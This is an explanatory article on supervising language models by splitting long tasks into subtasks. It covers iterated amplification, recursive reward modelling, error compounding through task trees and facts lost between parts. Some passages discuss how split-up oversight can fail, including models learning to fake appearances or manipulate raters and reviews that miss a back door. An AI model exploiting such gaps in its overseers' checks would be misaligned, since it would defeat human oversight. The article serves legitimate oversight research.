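# Errors and lost context when long tasks are split up to supervise language models

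## Why long tasks are split up for supervision

Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks whose answers help someone do or judge the original. AI safety researchers adopted it to supervise language models (programs that produce text, including computer code) when the work is too long or too specialised for a person to check in one piece. The overseer, the person or model that judges or corrects another model's work, checks small pieces instead. The method can fail if mistakes in the pieces grow as the pieces are combined, or if some facts about the whole are lost, which can happen even when everyone handles their own piece correctly.

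To train a model for a task, a developer needs a way to tell its better outputs from its worse ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this training signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no single person can understand enough about a city's transit system to judge a design for it well, and waiting ten years to see the results is too slow for training. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

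A task can be too long for people to supervise directly even when it takes no rare expertise. To judge a summary of a novel, somebody has to read the novel first, which takes many hours, as OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) points out. The research paper behind that announcement, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of a summary of an entire sub-field of science, which takes both time and expertise to judge. A developer could instead use something easier to measure, such as how often the words of the summary relate to the topic, but training strongly optimizes the model for whatever the developer measures. Christiano and colleagues warn that if user satisfaction stands in for long-term benefit to society, a model may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate people into giving high ratings.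 The problem of supervising such work with limited human effort is usually called scalable oversight.

### A small example

Suppose a model has to summarise a 12-page report on a town's water supply in one paragraph, and the overseer has time to read about three pages. The developer cuts the report into four parts of three pages each. The model summarises each part in a few sentences, then writes a summary of each half of the report from the two summaries that belong to it, and finally writes the paragraph from the two half-summaries. The result is a task tree:

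- Final paragraph on pages 1–12 (the root, height 2)
  - Summary of pages 1–6 (height 1)
    - Summary of pages 1–3 (leaf, height 0)
    - Summary of pages 4–6 (leaf, height 0)
  - Summary of pages 7–12 (height 1)
    - Summary of pages 7–9 (leaf, height 0)
    - Summary of pages 10–12 (leaf, height 0)

The decomposition is recursive, because the developer split the report into halves and then split the halves again. In the resulting tree, the root is the full task and the leaves are the smallest subtasks. A composition step is a point where the answers to several subtasks are combined into one, and this tree has three. The height of a point is the number of composition steps on the path to it from the lowest leaf beneath it, including the point itself. A message is the information passed from a subtask to the task above it, which here is a few sentences of summary.

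Only the leaf subtasks involve reading the report. Whoever writes the final paragraph works from two short messages without seeing the report, and an overseer can check that step by comparing the paragraph with the messages. This reduces the overseer's work but also risks errors and lost context.

A fixed rule can split up a text to be summarised, but other tasks take judgement to split. Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on climate change interventions. One subtask is to list the most promising interventions, which breaks down into narrower questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. A model for such work has to learn to split tasks as well as combine the answers.

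### Three proposals

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a method for training a model on questions that a person could not answer alone. A human expert H breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the current model X answer them, and H uses their answers to decide on a final one. The paper calls this team Amplify^H(X). X is then trained to give the team's answer on its own. At the start X answers at random, so the team is only as good as H. X first learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X learns those answers in turn. Each round uses a single level of splitting, but over many rounds X should come to approximate an enormous tree of people. The trained model does not contain this tree and may reach its answers in a quite different way. The standard for a good answer comes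 from how H splits the questions and combines the answers, with no outside measure of quality.

The experiments in that paper used five toy problems and replaced H with a hand-written algorithm, so they did not test the human part. In one problem, the model had to say where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 63 times. The algorithm splits 2*k* shuffles into *k* shuffles followed by another *k*, or σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)). X learned these problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the training loop can work when a correct way of splitting is already available, but, as the paper acknowledges, it is not evidence that people can find one for a transit system.

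*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which splits up the work of judging a model's outputs. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on the outputs of a model, which the paper calls an agent. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well with the reward model. This breaks down once the user can no longer tell good outputs from bad. Recursive reward modelling therefore trains a series of agents, each of which helps the user evaluate the next. In the paper's example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Helper agents, also trained through reward modelling, summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the user relies on their reports to judge the novel. The method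 assumes that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it. The paper admits exceptions, such as bare yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but argues that judging becomes easier than answering again if the user also asks for an explanation.

Researchers disagree about how much the human still does in this scheme. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) say in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* that it removes people from the loop entirely after the first iteration. Leike and colleagues say the user keeps giving feedback at every level but does a shrinking share of the evaluation. In both accounts, the person at the top depends more and more on messages from lower levels.

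Factored cognition is more a research question than a training method. The question is how much difficult thinking people can do in small, mostly independent pieces when nobody working on a piece knows the big picture. The research group Ought built its programme around this question. In a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but finish instantly from your point of view. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, that second layer alone provides 2,500 hours of work, and the question is which tasks would still be out of reach. A survey, *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), distinguishes factored cognition, which uses independent pieces, from process supervision, which breaks a task into a sequence of steps that depend on one another.

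Ought tested the idea on people. It trained no model in these trials, but hoped that records of such work would later serve as training data. Each participant judged only the answers to their own subquestions. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, mostly with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. Ought described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and suspected that the trials had not yet reached the hard part. A model trained on the results would not have to repeat the whole procedure, so the slowness matters less than it may seem to.

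### Producing an answer and judging one

Wu and colleagues describe useful subtasks as those that help a person "solve or evaluate" the larger task. These two uses fail in different ways. The tree for the water report splits the work of producing an answer, because the final paragraph is written from the messages. The developer could instead have one model read all twelve pages and write the paragraph, and then split the evaluation. One person would check the paragraph against pages 1–3, another against pages 4–6, and so on, and someone would combine their findings into a verdict.

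When the work of writing a summary is split up, a mistake in one of the smallest subtasks can end up in the summary. When the evaluation is split up instead, the summary may be fine and the verdict wrong. The harm then comes through training, because the model learns to produce whatever earns a good verdict. Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation overlooks one aspect of the work, the agent being trained might change that aspect in any direction. The two uses can overlap. Iterated amplification splits up the production of answers, but the question may call for a judgement, as when the human asks which of two transit designs is better. OpenAI's experiment with books split up both tasks. A model summarized short sections and then summarized those summaries, and people judged the higher-level summaries with the help of the ones below.

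Since then, splitting long tasks has become much less necessary for producing the output. The models that Wu and colleagues used had a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is far too little for a book. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of one million tokens for a model released in September 2026 and since succeeded by Fable 5.2. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words, or several novels.

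A human overseer reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read 750,000 words. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and it expects the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for experts to follow. Outside software, when a model drafts a group statement from 1,000 people's opinions, it is already hard to tell whether the statement includes opinions that nobody held. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests task decomposition as one way to supervise this drafting.

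Having another model read everything as overseer still requires somebody to train and check that overseer, which again takes a reliable source of judgement. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training on human approval tends to leave behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. There is therefore a real need to split up the judgement, but little track record of doing so. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

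### Two assumptions

Everything above assumes that mistakes in the parts stay small when the parts are combined, and that the parts contain what matters about the whole. Either assumption can fail without the other. If the model misreads a flow rate on page 5 of the water report, the wrong figure may reach the final paragraph and distort its conclusion. The second assumption could fail if page 2 promises a new well and the budget on page 11 has no money for it. Each summary may be accurate and still reasonably leave the detail out, because it looks minor until someone compares the two pages.

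Leike and colleagues list as an open question whether errors by agent A₍ₖ₋₁₎ cause larger ones in agent Aₖ or whether training can dampen them, for instance by using several agents together or by training agents to find errors. If the growth of errors is limited, one can argue, as in a proof by induction, that a sound first agent leads to a sound second agent, and so on through the series. Without a limit, this argument fails. In the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues, the team was slightly less accurate at each new level than X had been at the level below, because one correct answer required several correct subanswers. The drop was small, but the method of splitting these problems was correct by design.

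Leike and colleagues require the split of an evaluation to be exhaustive, and suggest that one agent propose the split while another looks for aspects it leaves out. Even an exhaustive split may not be enough. Mai and colleagues give the example of a program that books a restaurant for a group in three parts: ask a person which restaurants they like, find one that suits everybody, and book a table. Each part is harmless, but if they are combined in the wrong order, the program books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentioned before looking for one that suits the group. They use "part-to-complete generalization" for the hope that a model with good feedback on the parts will also learn to combine them well. They expect this to hold to some extent, but say that it still needs testing.

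Bowkis and colleagues describe a harder case, in which researchers combine many studies to judge whether a new model is safe. Each study may be correct within its stated uncertainty. But if the studies share a questionable premise, they will tend to be wrong together, and anyone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. A reviewer who checks one study at a time has little chance of noticing that they share it.

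Christiano and colleagues require only that the team of H and several copies of X do better than one copy. Even a 10% gain from ten copies would give X something to learn from, and they point out that human organisations often outperform individuals by much more than that. This is a fair argument that splitting can help, but it does not establish either assumption. A team may improve with every round of training and still never learn of the missing money for the well if no message mentions it.

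## How errors grow as partial answers are combined

Suppose one leaf summary of the water report misreads the flow rate as 40 litres per second when the page has 400. Whoever writes the summary of pages 1–6 may leave the figure out, which stops the mistake from spreading. Or they may keep it and infer that the town's supply falls short of demand, and whoever writes the final paragraph may then infer that the town needs a new well. The misreading has now led to three wrong statements, although neither of the later inferences was careless. Error compounding is this growth of mistakes as answers pass through successive steps.

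A final answer can be bad even if errors did not compound. The parts themselves may be hard. If a tenth of the statements are wrong in both the leaf summaries and the final paragraph, the error rate is poor but has not grown. One composition step may also have failed on its own. A model that swaps the cost figures from two correct half-summaries has made a new mistake, which it could also have made in a tree with no other merges.

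A subtler cause of error is input unlike what the model saw in training. Developers often train a model to continue correct material, which is called teacher forcing, but in use the model continues its own output. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) describes this mismatch, called exposure bias, in models that generate video. Small errors at each step can then add up linearly in expectation and quadratically in the worst case. Similarly, a model that learned to merge summaries written by people may make mistakes when merging summaries written by models, even if every statement in them is true.

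An experimenter can tell these causes apart by changing the messages a merge receives. If the merge still fails on correct messages in a familiar style, the merge itself is at fault. If it fails only when the style changes, the cause is unfamiliar input. If it handles correct messages well but fails because of a mistake in the messages it actually receives, errors are compounding.

### The arithmetic of a large tree

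Adding levels of subtasks would do no harm if every subtask were done perfectly. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that a model working in small contexts can solve any computable problem by recursive splitting, but their proof assumes that every call to the model is correct. When calls can be wrong, the number of subtasks affects how likely the final answer is to be right.

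Suppose a hypothetical tree has 224 subtasks, with 200 leaves, 20 subtasks above them, three above those and one root. Suppose also that each subtask is right with probability *p*, that mistakes are independent, and that no later step repairs them. The chance that the whole tree is free of mistakes is then *p*²²⁴. At *p* = 0.99 this is about 10%, and the tree contains 2.2 mistakes on average.

A single fact passes through only one leaf and the three composition steps above it, so it reaches the final summary intact with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. A final summary that uses ten facts from ten different leaves falls in between, since it depends on at most 24 subtasks.

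| What has to be right | Subtasks involved | Each right 99% of the time | Each right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the tree | 224 | 10% | 80% |
| Ten facts from ten leaves | up to 24 | 79% | 98% |
| One fact | 4 | 96% | 99.6% |

The top row applies when one mistake anywhere spoils the result, as in a proof or a program whose parts all have to run. It also applies to a developer who wants to keep the intermediate answers as training data. The middle row applies to someone who reads a summary to learn what a report concludes, because most mistakes in the leaves concern details that never reach the root. The bottom row applies to a reader who needs a particular fact.

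Two of these rows apply to a question overseers often ask, which is whether anything in a codebase looks like a back door. Evidence of a real back door in one file has to pass through four subtasks, so the tree misses it about 4% of the time. But if each of the 200 leaves also has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, 87% of clean codebases will produce at least one. Whoever combines the answers then has to rule out the false alarms without also dismissing a report of a real back door.

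The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. If the same model does every subtask, its mistakes will tend to cluster on the same badly scanned pages or the same misunderstood term. For a given error rate, this clustering makes flawless trees more common. In the extreme case where all 224 subtasks succeed or fail together, 99% of trees have no mistakes. But the other 1% are wrong throughout, with no disagreements between their parts that might reveal the mistakes.

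### Whether old mistakes die out

The product formula also assumes that a mistake, once made, is permanent and never spreads. A simple model relaxes this. Let *e*(*h*) be the share of wrong statements in the messages at height *h*. Then

*e*(*h* + 1) = *s* · *e*(*h*) + *c*

where *c* is the share of new errors that a composition step introduces. The survival ratio *s* describes what happens to the old ones. If 4% of the statements going into a merge are wrong and *s* is 0.5, they account for 2% of wrong statements coming out. If *s* is above 1, each wrong statement leads on average to more than its share of wrong statements at the next height.

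With *e*(0) = *c* = 0.02, again as an illustration, the share of wrong statements develops as follows.

| Survival ratio *s* | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 3.5% | 3.75% | 4% |
| 1 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 22% |
| 1.2 | 4.4% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 64% |

When *s* is below 1, the error share levels off at *c*/(1 − *s*), however tall the tree is. When *s* equals 1, it grows by *c* at each step. When *s* is above 1, it grows by more at each step until the model no longer applies, because the error share cannot exceed 100%. Leike and colleagues left open whether *s* stays below 1 for recursive reward modelling. Even if it does, the error share can still be high. At *s* = 0.9, it levels off at 20%, ten times the rate in the leaves.

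Merging two messages can lower *s* if they overlap. If pages 1–3 of the water report give the town's daily consumption and pages 4–6 give a supply far below it, a careful writer may suspect the flow rate and flag it or drop it. The writer can catch the mistake this way only if something in the other message conflicts with it. If each fact appears in just one part of the text, the writer has nothing to compare it with.

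Summaries also remove mistakes by leaving statements out, but this lowers *s* only if the merge is more likely to drop wrong statements than right ones, for instance because the wrong ones fit nothing else in the message. If a merge keeps 50 of 100 statements at random, and 4 of the 100 were wrong, about 2 of the 50 will be wrong. The share of mistakes is still about 4%, so *s* is 1.

Mistakes about who or what a passage concerns increase *s*. If a leaf summary of a novel gives the murderer the wrong name, the next writer may attach a motive, an arrest and a trial to the wrong character. Those statements are all false but consistent with each other, which makes the original mistake harder to notice.

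### Splitting, solving and merging measured separately

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, had a language model split each problem into a tree of subproblems, solve the leaves and merge the answers. The model could also mark one subproblem as needing the answer to another, which turns the tree into a more general graph. They tested Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, on 100 problems at each of six sizes.

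Their main task was to take the letter at a given position in every word of a list and join those letters in order. An answer counted as right only if every letter was right. The table gives their results for prompts with worked examples of other kinds of task but none of this one.

| Words in the list | Splits right | Merges right | Leaves right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 93% |
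| 10 | 100% | 99% | 93% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% | 92% | 42% |
| 70 | 100% | 85% | 93% | 28% |
| 90 | 100% | 81% | 90% | 11% |

As the length grew from 10 to 90 words, the accuracy of the whole answer fell from 85% to 11%, though the leaves stayed almost as reliable. Most of the drop therefore came from the merges, which got worse as the lists to be joined got longer, and from the number of steps, all of which had to succeed.

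According to the published counts, the model made about 26 calls per problem at 70 and 90 words, which fits a tree with 16 leaves and five merges. If mistakes were independent and permanent, the whole answer would be correct roughly 14% of the time at 70 words (0.93¹⁶ × 0.85⁵) and 6% at 90 (0.90¹⁶ × 0.81⁵). The measured figures are nearly twice as high, so either the mistakes clustered in the same problems or later steps repaired some of them. The averages are not enough to tell which.

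Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues use the same kind of product to derive two conditions that must hold before splitting can beat solving a problem directly. The chance of both splitting and merging correctly has to exceed the chance of solving the whole problem directly, and each part has to be easier than the whole. In their experiment, they compared splitting with a method that reasoned through the entire list several times and chose the most consistent answer. Splitting started to do better somewhere between 10 and 20 words. It was still unreliable on long lists because errors compounded, but the other method did worse.

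They also looked at individual cases, in which a mistake in one leaf often carried through to the root. In a different task, which involved reversing a list, the model once wrote a subproblem without including the list, so the answers below the root were useless. The merging prompt allowed the model to fix mistakes, and at the root the model ignored those answers and solved the problem directly, so *s* in the simple model was zero for that step.

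The model could recover from such errors because the merging prompt repeated the original problem and the problem was small enough to solve in one go. Neither condition holds for a book or a codebase, where nobody at the top of the tree reads the source.

### Models that see their own mistakes

So far *c*, the rate of new errors, has been a constant, but it was not constant in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on long chains of very easy steps. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models did not have to plan anything or know anything beyond the dictionary.

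All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

A longer history could cause this by itself, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they added errors. They call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. A wrong total carried forward does not explain the result, because a turn counts as correct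 if the model adds the right number to whatever total it had before.

Larger models handled long tasks better but still struggled with earlier errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but got worse when it did. Asking the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, while deleting the earlier history helped. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every previous answer was wrong. The authors suggest that reinforcement learning made these models aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or that removing old reasoning from the history reduced the history's influence.

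The simple model can include self-conditioning if we assume that new errors rise in proportion to old ones. Then *c* becomes *c*₀ + *k* · *e*(*h*), and the equation becomes *e*(*h* + 1) = (*s* + *k*) · *e*(*h*) + *c*₀, which has the same effect as a larger survival ratio. Even if a merge catches half of the old mistakes, errors may still grow if the surviving mistakes lead the model to make enough new ones.

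Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 2025 result for such models is more relevant, though it comes from one model family and one artificial task. A task tree also limits how far errors spread, because subtasks at the same height do not see each other's work and a bad leaf can affect only the steps above it. When a model instead revises one running summary from beginning to end, every later step works from the earlier mistakes.

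### Amplification in teams of models

Developers now often divide work among several agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, in 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Teams whose members worked independently, with their outputs joined together, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a central agent that checked the others' work.

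The 17.2 figure is an estimate, based on an analysis of the text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers, since single agents failed 53% of the tasks on average and no team could fail even twice as often. Kim and colleagues also report the ordinary measure, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which was about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they controlled for other features of the teams, the measure that produced the 17.2 figure had no significant effect of its own on success.

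*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) presents the amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about the ratio of failure probabilities. If *n* agents each err with probability *p* and any one error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so it is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent. The main teams that Kim and colleagues compared had no more than four agents, so the 17.2 is far above this limit and must measure something other than a ratio of failure probabilities. The theorem is still useful because it also covers teams with a hub that detects a share *d* of the errors. By the same arithmetic, the hub lowers the limit from *n* to *n*(1 − *d*). A hub that catches three errors in four therefore lets a team of four do about as well as one agent.

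In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose agents checked or challenged one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents. The reduction was largest, at 31.4%, in financial analysis, where the outputs were structured numbers that are easy to compare. Teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more errors than single agents. Even with checking, rounding and unit errors were more common in the most elaborate teams than in single agents because they spread from one agent to the next.

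*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports less hopeful results for groups in which models see each other's answers. Large models reached near-total consensus and corrected hardly any errors, while small ones stayed more independent. Its explanation is that capable models write more persuasive justifications, which makes the others more likely to defer. The two findings are compatible if the difference lies in the instructions. An agent told to cross-check can lower *s*, but one that only reads a confident message may not.

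### Must a long chain fail?

The best-known argument about compounding errors concerns single models, not trees. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. If every token has a probability ε of being an unrecoverable mistake, a text of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially toward zero as *n* grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun and calculates that at ε = 1% the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens. LeCun later put the argument on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

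The algebra is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions, which Miranda lists as a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way to undo an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still assumes that the model itself cannot roll back an early error, and proposes a training method to get around this.

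Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not by itself improve the outlook, because self-conditioning is a form of dependence that makes long tasks harder than the formula predicts. The critics' more optimistic view requires dependence in which errors cluster in a few places or later text corrects earlier text.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) divide the *n* tokens of a text into *k* decisive ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a much larger group that are almost certain given the context. The chance that the whole text is correct is then roughly (1 − ε₁)ᵏ(1 − ε₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where ε₁ is the error rate for decisive tokens and ε₂, the rate for the rest, is close to zero. They argue that this chance no longer falls exponentially with length if *k* grows more slowly than the text or stops growing.

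But that condition is a hypothesis, and the evidence Arbuzov and colleagues cite does not establish it. That evidence is a finding that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If the share stays at 9%, *k* grows in proportion to the text's length, and the decline is still exponential, though slower. With a 1% error rate on the decisive tokens and none on the others, a text of 1,000 tokens would be right 40% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens 0.01% of the time. They describe their account as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured its three quantities together on one benchmark.

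The stronger reply is that a system can recover from errors. Miranda proposes a process with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text that is on track has a chance *a* of going off, and a text that is off track has a fixed chance *r* of returning. If a share *q* of texts is off track now, the share one step later is (1 − *a* − *r*)*q* + *a*. This is the survival-ratio equation with *s* = 1 − *a* − *r* and *c* = *a*. If *a* is 1% and there is no recovery, 63% of texts are off track after 100 steps, and eventually all of them are. With a 10% chance of recovery per step, the share never exceeds about 9%. Miranda planned to test which process fits real systems that work with an automatic checker, such as one for mathematical proofs, but had not reported results.

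The forum discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives a version of the argument that does not assume errors are independent. If a model's predictions differ at all from the source of its training text, then almost any text it writes becomes exponentially less likely, as the text gets longer, to be produced by that source than the source's typical text. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that the model is wrong, because a correct report in an unusual style would also be very unlikely to come from the original writers.

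A long chain of fallible steps can succeed if errors are corrected along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. A 1% error rate would normally end such an attempt after about 100 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call and corrected errors at every step by voting. The product formula still applies to the corrected steps, so an even chance of success requires fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves, and voting brought the error rate down far enough. Conditions were favourable because the solution method is known and every step has exactly one right answer.

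Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, calculate how reliable a check must be when a model can retry rejected steps. The model makes up to *R* attempts at each step, stopping when the check accepts a result. Let ρ be the highest chance of rejection and α the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. A chain of *N* steps then stays correct throughout with probability at least [(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ. Allowing more attempts brings the first factor closer to 1 but doesn't change α, because the procedure keeps the first result that passes. To be 95% sure of a flawless chain of 100 steps, no more than about one in 2,000 accepted results can be wrong. Liu and colleagues note that this is a worst case, which applies only if accepted errors are irreversible. A system that can repair them may manage with a weaker check.

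In a task tree, how fast errors grow depends on which steps form the chain. If each merge combines ten messages, a text with a million leaves needs only six levels of merging, and a fact passes through seven subtasks on its way to the root. If each subtask preserves it 99% of the time, the fact reaches the root 93% of the time, compared with 96% in the tree of 200 leaves, even though the text is 5,000 times as long. But the chance that the entire tree is free of mistakes does fall exponentially with the number of leaves, as in LeCun's formula.

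## Properties of the whole that no part shows

A task tree can give a wrong answer even without the initial mistake that error compounding requires. Suppose three people each get one of the groups {1, 2, 9}, {3, 4, 10} and {7, 8, 11}, and report its median, the middle number when the group is in order. The reports are 2, 4 and 8. A fourth person takes the median of those and gets 4. All four people calculated correctly, but the median of all nine numbers is 7.

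A cleverer fourth person would not have done better. The groups {0, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 8, 9} also have medians 2, 4 and 8, and their overall median really is 4. Both cases produce the same reports, so nobody who sees only the reports can tell which case they came from.

A whole-level property is a fact about the full material that nobody can recover from the subtasks' messages, however well the subtasks choose them. This assumes the messages are limited, since otherwise each subtask could pass on its entire part. More precisely, a fact is a whole-level property for a given split and set of permitted messages if, for any rule the subtasks use to choose their messages, there are two versions of the material that produce the same messages but differ in that fact.

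The overall median meets this test when each person may pass on only one number from their own group. If one group holds only tiny numbers and another only huge ones, the overall median is the median of the remaining group. Any group could be the remaining one, so each person has to report their group's median. But the two cases above show that the group medians are not enough to find the overall median.

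Finding the second-smallest number is easier. In a group of three, the second-smallest number is the median, so if each person reports that, the reports are again 2, 4 and 8. The second-smallest of these is 4, but the right answer is 2. If each person instead reports their two smallest numbers, the fourth person receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8 and can find the right answer. This works for groups of any size, because the two smallest numbers in the whole list are always among the two smallest in their own groups.

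*Data Cube*, a 1990s database paper by Gray and colleagues, classifies calculations by what each part must report for the whole to be calculated. A total is "distributive", because the total of the whole is the total of the parts' totals. An average is "algebraic", because each part can send a fixed-length message containing its sum and count. Averaging the parts' averages goes wrong if the parts differ in size. Finding the two smallest numbers is also algebraic. The median and the most frequent value are "holistic", because no fixed-length summary is enough for parts of every size.

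The fourth person can find even the median if they can ask questions. They might ask how many numbers in each group are below 7. The answers are 2, 2 and 0, so four numbers are below 7, which makes 7 the fifth of nine. Each answer is a single number, though it may take several rounds of guessing to reach 7. Whether a fact gets lost therefore depends on the task, what the messages may contain, and whether anyone can go back and ask.

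### Exact reports that leave out the answer

Language models lose information in the same way when they exchange judgements instead of facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents, one that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector the firm delivered. Each connector is equally likely to be either of two types, independently of the other. If each agent reports the probability that the connectors match, both correctly report 50%, whatever they have seen. Their reports therefore give no information about whether the connectors match, although combining what the agents know would give the answer.

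They measure this by comparing the best possible prediction from exact reports with the best possible prediction from the underlying evidence:

reporting loss = *H*(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*, *U*)

Here *H* is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome *Y*. *S* is what every agent knows, *P* is the set of exact probability reports, and *U* is all the agents' private evidence. For the connectors, the loss is one bit, which is the entire answer to a yes-or-no question.

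In Chu and Shen's experiment, one agent knew an order's requirements (connector, capacity and temperature) and another knew a product's specifications. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases. When a fixed rule passed the specifications themselves to a model, the model was right in all 60. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly correct probabilities, so for them the whole gap came from the form of the message. In another task, where Chu and Shen could vary the reporting loss, the measured penalty for the larger of those two models stayed within 0.02 nats of the theoretical penalty (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

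Combining the agents' probabilities is sometimes enough. When three agents each had a separate, 70% reliable sensor reading of the same machine, their reports gave exactly the right combined probability, once the calculation allowed for an inspection result that all three had seen. The readings were independent given the machine's true state, so each was evidence on its own, unlike a connector type, which is evidence of a match only when the other connector's type is also known.

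An evaluator who checks one part of a split-up task might naturally report a verdict such as "this file is probably safe". If the danger lies in how two files fit together, separate verdicts on them may reveal nothing about it, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

The general theory here is communication complexity, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded in 1979. It deals with how many bits separated parties must exchange to compute a result that depends on all their inputs. *Silo-Bench* (2026) uses it to sort test tasks for teams of models into three levels of difficulty.

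### Kinds of loss

In work with text, whole-level properties come in several kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of loss | Example | What would have preserved the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning fixed by distant context | Page 1 of a contract defines "equipment" as machines bought after 2020. Page 40 promises free repair of all equipment. | Giving the definition to whoever reads page 40 |
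| Importance revealed later | Chapter 2 of a novel mentions that the gardener is left-handed. In chapter 30, only a left-handed person could have fired the shot. | Reporting every trait of every minor character, or asking again about chapter 2 |
| Many faint signs | Each of 40 departments paid the same firm £4,900 once. Payments of £5,000 need approval. | Reporting totals for each firm |
| Contradiction between parts | The protocol of a medical trial excludes people over 65. The results include a patient of 71. | Reporting the age limit and the highest age |
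| Something absent throughout | No chapter of a ferry's safety manual explains how to evacuate passengers in wheelchairs. | A yes-or-no answer on this point from every chapter |
| Order or cause | One log shows files vanishing at 02:11, another a server restarting at 02:14. Both summaries say "overnight", and a reader blames the restart. | Reporting exact times |

The message itself can be false when the context it depends on is distant, whereas in the other rows every message can be true. Whoever summarises page 40 will write that the supplier repairs all equipment, which is a fair reading of that page but wrong about the contract. Wu and colleagues' model made this kind of error when it misread the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*.

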